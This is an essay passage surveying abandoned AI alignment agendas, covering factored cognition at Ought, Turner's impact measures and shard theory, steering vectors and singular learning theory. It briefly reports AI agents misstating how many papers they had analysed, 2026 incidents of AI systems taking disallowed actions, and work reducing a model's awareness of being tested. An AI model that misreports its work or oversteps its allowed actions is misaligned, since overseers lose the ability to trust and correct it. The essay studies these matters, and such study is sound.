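Some of the original idea survives in the product. In 2022, Ought explained how Elicit might find out whether a study was double-blind by breaking the question down until a small model only had to check whether one paragraph mentioned a placebo. Stuhlmüller gave a newer example in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. His team had asked AI agents to analyse about 100 papers on the risks of a cancer drug. When the team asked how many they had analysed, the agents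 replied that they had not done all 100. Elicit tries to prevent this with a small programming language that applies the same step to every document.

Stuhlmüller has a product to sell, but he said it was still an open question how much of the solution lies in checking an AI's process and how much in checking its results. Ought's first question was whether people could supervise a superhuman system by dividing up its work. Elicit's success doesn't settle that question, because a pharmaceutical company can pay for a reliable summary of 10,000 papers whatever the answer is.

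### Impact measures

Alex Turner, now at Google DeepMind, moved on from two agendas and published his assessment of both in October 2024. The first was impact measures, rules that discourage an AI from causing large side effects. Nobody can list everything a cleaning robot must not break, but it may be easier to penalise any action that clearly has a large effect.

Turner measured how much an action changed the agent's ability to achieve other, randomly chosen goals, an approach he called attainable utility preservation. Earlier researchers had measured how much an action changed the world.

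Suppose an agent can take a shortcut by pushing a crate into a corner, where it will be stuck for good. If the agent does nothing, it could score 8, 6 and 4 on three random goals. After the push, it could score 8, 0 and 1. The scores change by 3 on average, so the agent loses 3 points for pushing the crate. If the shortcut is worth only 2 points, the agent will go around. The rule penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from gathering power it does not need.

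Turner worked on this from 2018 to 2022. The method did well in tiny grid worlds, and in 2020 he showed it also worked in a larger, more chaotic game. In 2024 he was still fond of the work, but AI had developed differently from what he had expected. He thought a robot controlled by a language model was unlikely to take an order to clean a room so literally that it smashed the vases to finish sooner. He wrote that the work had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He thought it might one day make AI agents check with people before taking drastic actions, or that perhaps people could simply ask them to.

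That last suggestion looks optimistic after the incidents of 2026, in which AI systems took actions their developers had disallowed. A system can understand what people want and still do something drastic. Turner's method has not had a comparable test on such agents, so these incidents are a reason to reexamine it, but not evidence that it would have helped.

### Shard theory

Turner developed his second agenda, shard theory, with Quintin Pope in 2022. Most arguments about misaligned AI were about what goal a trained system would end up with. Turner and Pope thought that both people and AI systems have many partial goals, which they called shards, and that each becomes active in certain situations. For example, people tend to care more about a friend who is in the room, because they mostly learned to care about others face to face. If AI systems work similarly, they might not need perfect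 values, as long as enough of their shards favour human welfare. Daniel Filan (2023), introducing his interview with Pope, described shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

One critic objected that supporters of shard theory ignored the most interesting question, how a rational agent emerges from a collection of shards. Turner replied that he had more to write but had burned out before he got past the introductory material. Some readers had told him that everybody already knew that material, or that they had thought of it first, but he did not think they understood it.

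At the end of 2022 he turned to experiments. He was tired of arguing online, AI was advancing quickly, and a fellow researcher, Andrew Critch, had persuaded him that people would take more interest in his ideas if he first did something they did not know how to do.

Turner and his collaborators studied a network that moves a mouse through a maze towards some cheese. As they expected, they found that it had several goals, which depended on the situation. Subtracting one pattern of the network's activity made the mouse ignore the cheese. The team then used similar patterns to control what the language model GPT-2 XL wrote. MATS, a training programme where Turner is a mentor, credits this work with introducing steering vectors in its profile of him, *Alex Turner*. Turner himself claims to have popularised them. Anthropic later used the same kind of tool to reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness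 of being tested.

In his 2024 assessment, Turner still considered shard theory broadly correct. He wished he had called it a frame instead of a theory, and had set out its claims one by one so that people could criticise them more easily. He also hoped to supervise others in formalising it.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory's main advocate in alignment, by contrast, became more committed to it over time. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory to explain how models with many redundant parameters learn. It connects a network's ability to generalise to new examples with the geometry of its loss function, which measures how badly the network performs at each possible setting of its weights.

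The central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which describes how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. In a model with a single weight *w* and loss *w*², the loss is below ε whenever *w* lies between −√ε and √ε. That range has a width of 2ε^(1/2), and the exponent, 1/2, is the learning coefficient. If the loss is *w*⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so the coefficient is 1/4.

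| Loss must be below | Width when loss is *w*² | Width when loss is *w*⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The second valley has a flatter bottom, so many more settings of the weights are nearly as good as the best one. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it can be much lower, because many changes to the weights hardly affect the output.

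A lower λ means better generalisation, at least for an idealised learner that considers every possible setting of the weights and favours those that fit the data. With *n* examples, its expected error on new data exceeds the minimum by about λ/*n*. After 1,000 examples, the excess is about 0.0005 for the first valley and 0.00025 for the second.

The theory also predicts sudden changes. The idealised learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of *n* × loss + λ ln *n*. Suppose a simple solution has a λ of 10 and a complicated one has a λ of 30, but the simple one's loss is 0.02 higher. The learner will prefer the simple solution until it has seen about 9,100 examples, then switch to the complicated one. This matters for alignment because a model that behaved well early in training could later switch to a different way of solving the same problem.

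Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, worked out how to apply these ideas to alignment. In its founding announcement, the nonprofit Timaeus credits him with establishing its agenda. Its first leaders were Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, both trained in theoretical physics, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student with a background in mathematics. Murfet was still a professor at the time. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan (2024) discussed with him what the theory could do for alignment and whether it would speed up AI.

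Murfet then gave up a tenured professorship, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*. He writes in MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* that he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus.

In one of the group's main results, Hoogland and colleagues repeatedly estimated the learning coefficient around a network's current weights during training, using a small language model and another small network of the same general design. The coefficient changed in distinct stages, which coincided with changes in the networks' internal structure and behaviour. This supports the idea that geometry and development are related. However, the exact theorems do not automatically apply to the models companies train, because companies adjust one set of weights step by step and the idealised learner in the theorems works differently.

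Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden helped found Resolution in June 2026. Resolution describes their work as one of the few alignment agendas to connect pure theory with practical applications to models with billions of parameters. It also acknowledges that the theory might show developers when to intervene in training, but cannot show them what behaviour to aim for. The founders hope that scalable oversight will provide that.

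### Did the evidence end these agendas?

Nobody refuted any of the four abandoned agendas. Christiano had the strongest technical reason to abandon his, because he could describe cases that amplification would probably not handle. Ought's results were modest and fragile, but its researchers had specific ideas for improving the method. Turner's impact measure passed its tests, and he still believes in shard theory. Personal taste, exhaustion and the pace of AI progress mattered at least as much as any result when Turner left shard theory and Ought's leaders turned to a product.

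Lack of money does not explain the endings either. Ought announced that it had raised $3.8 million in donations. Open Philanthropy's *Ought* (2020) records a grant of $1,593,333 for general support and describes Ought as an organisation researching factored cognition, though its main experiments had already ended. The grant record *Alexander Turner* shows that Turner was awarded $220,000 in January 2023 for a year's work on shard theory and interpretability, just after he had stopped working mainly on shard theory.

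These funders supported people and organisations, who were free to change direction. To keep factored cognition going, a funder would have had to pay specifically for the next experiment and find someone else to run it. This seems possible, because Ought had published its data and a list of improvements. When someone asked in 2022 whether anyone outside Elicit was still researching the idea, Ought was at first unsure, then named interested researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind. Their interest did not depend on Ought, but none of them had taken over its programme of experiments with people.

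Institutions have done more for learning theory. The University of Sydney held a programme on the mathematics of AI safety in November 2025, which Murfet organised with Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson. The programme's page describes Edmund Lau of the UK AI Security Institute as a leader of the Alignment Project's call for research on learning theory. The call can pay for work by people Murfet has never met. But he had spent years developing the subject before the government asked for proposals, so the call does not show that an institution could have started the agenda without him.

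Amplification and debate make the most informative comparison. Both came from the same small group at OpenAI, and both faced the problem that some arguments are too large for anyone to check. Irving kept working on debate and, with others, produced a new protocol and a theorem about when it works. Christiano stopped working on amplification, which is now one item in Resolution's list of scalable oversight topics.

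Irving's persistence could explain the difference, but so could the two methods' different prospects. Christiano wanted a method that would work in the worst case and thought Irving wanted one that was good enough in practice, so the same obstacle gave Christiano more reason to leave. The methods are also so closely related that people who might have repaired amplification could work on debate instead.

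Leaving an agenda also had benefits. Christiano went on to work on ELK, and Turner's experiments led to steering vectors, which many other researchers use. If Turner had spent 2023 defending shard theory, the field might have had a better theory, but steering vectors would probably have come later or from someone else.

### How little these cases can prove

Suppose someone lists four agendas with lasting champions, all still active, and four without, all abandoned. If champions made no difference, a random set of eight agendas, half of them still active, would split this way only one time in 70. But the split is worthless as evidence if the person chose the first four because they were famous survivors and the other four because they had ended.

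The real cases are also less clear-cut. Agent foundations continued elsewhere after MIRI's leaders gave up on it, and ARC made much of its recent progress while Christiano was working for the government. The abandoned agendas aren't independent cases, because Turner started two of them and Ought was testing an assumption behind Christiano's. Failure could also have caused the departures, since researchers are more likely to leave an agenda that is already going badly.

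Relying on people who wrote about why they stopped leaves out the many who didn't. Founders have more reason to announce a new project than to announce its end. In 2023, for example, Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal, an agent foundations nonprofit, and expected significant progress within "months to years". Readers cannot tell from the announcement whether the project later failed, changed or ran out of money.

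A fairer test would start with a complete list of agendas from some past year, such as an old edition of Arb Research's inventory. Someone would record which agendas had a committed champion and how promising independent reviewers thought each one was, then check what had happened to each agenda several years later.
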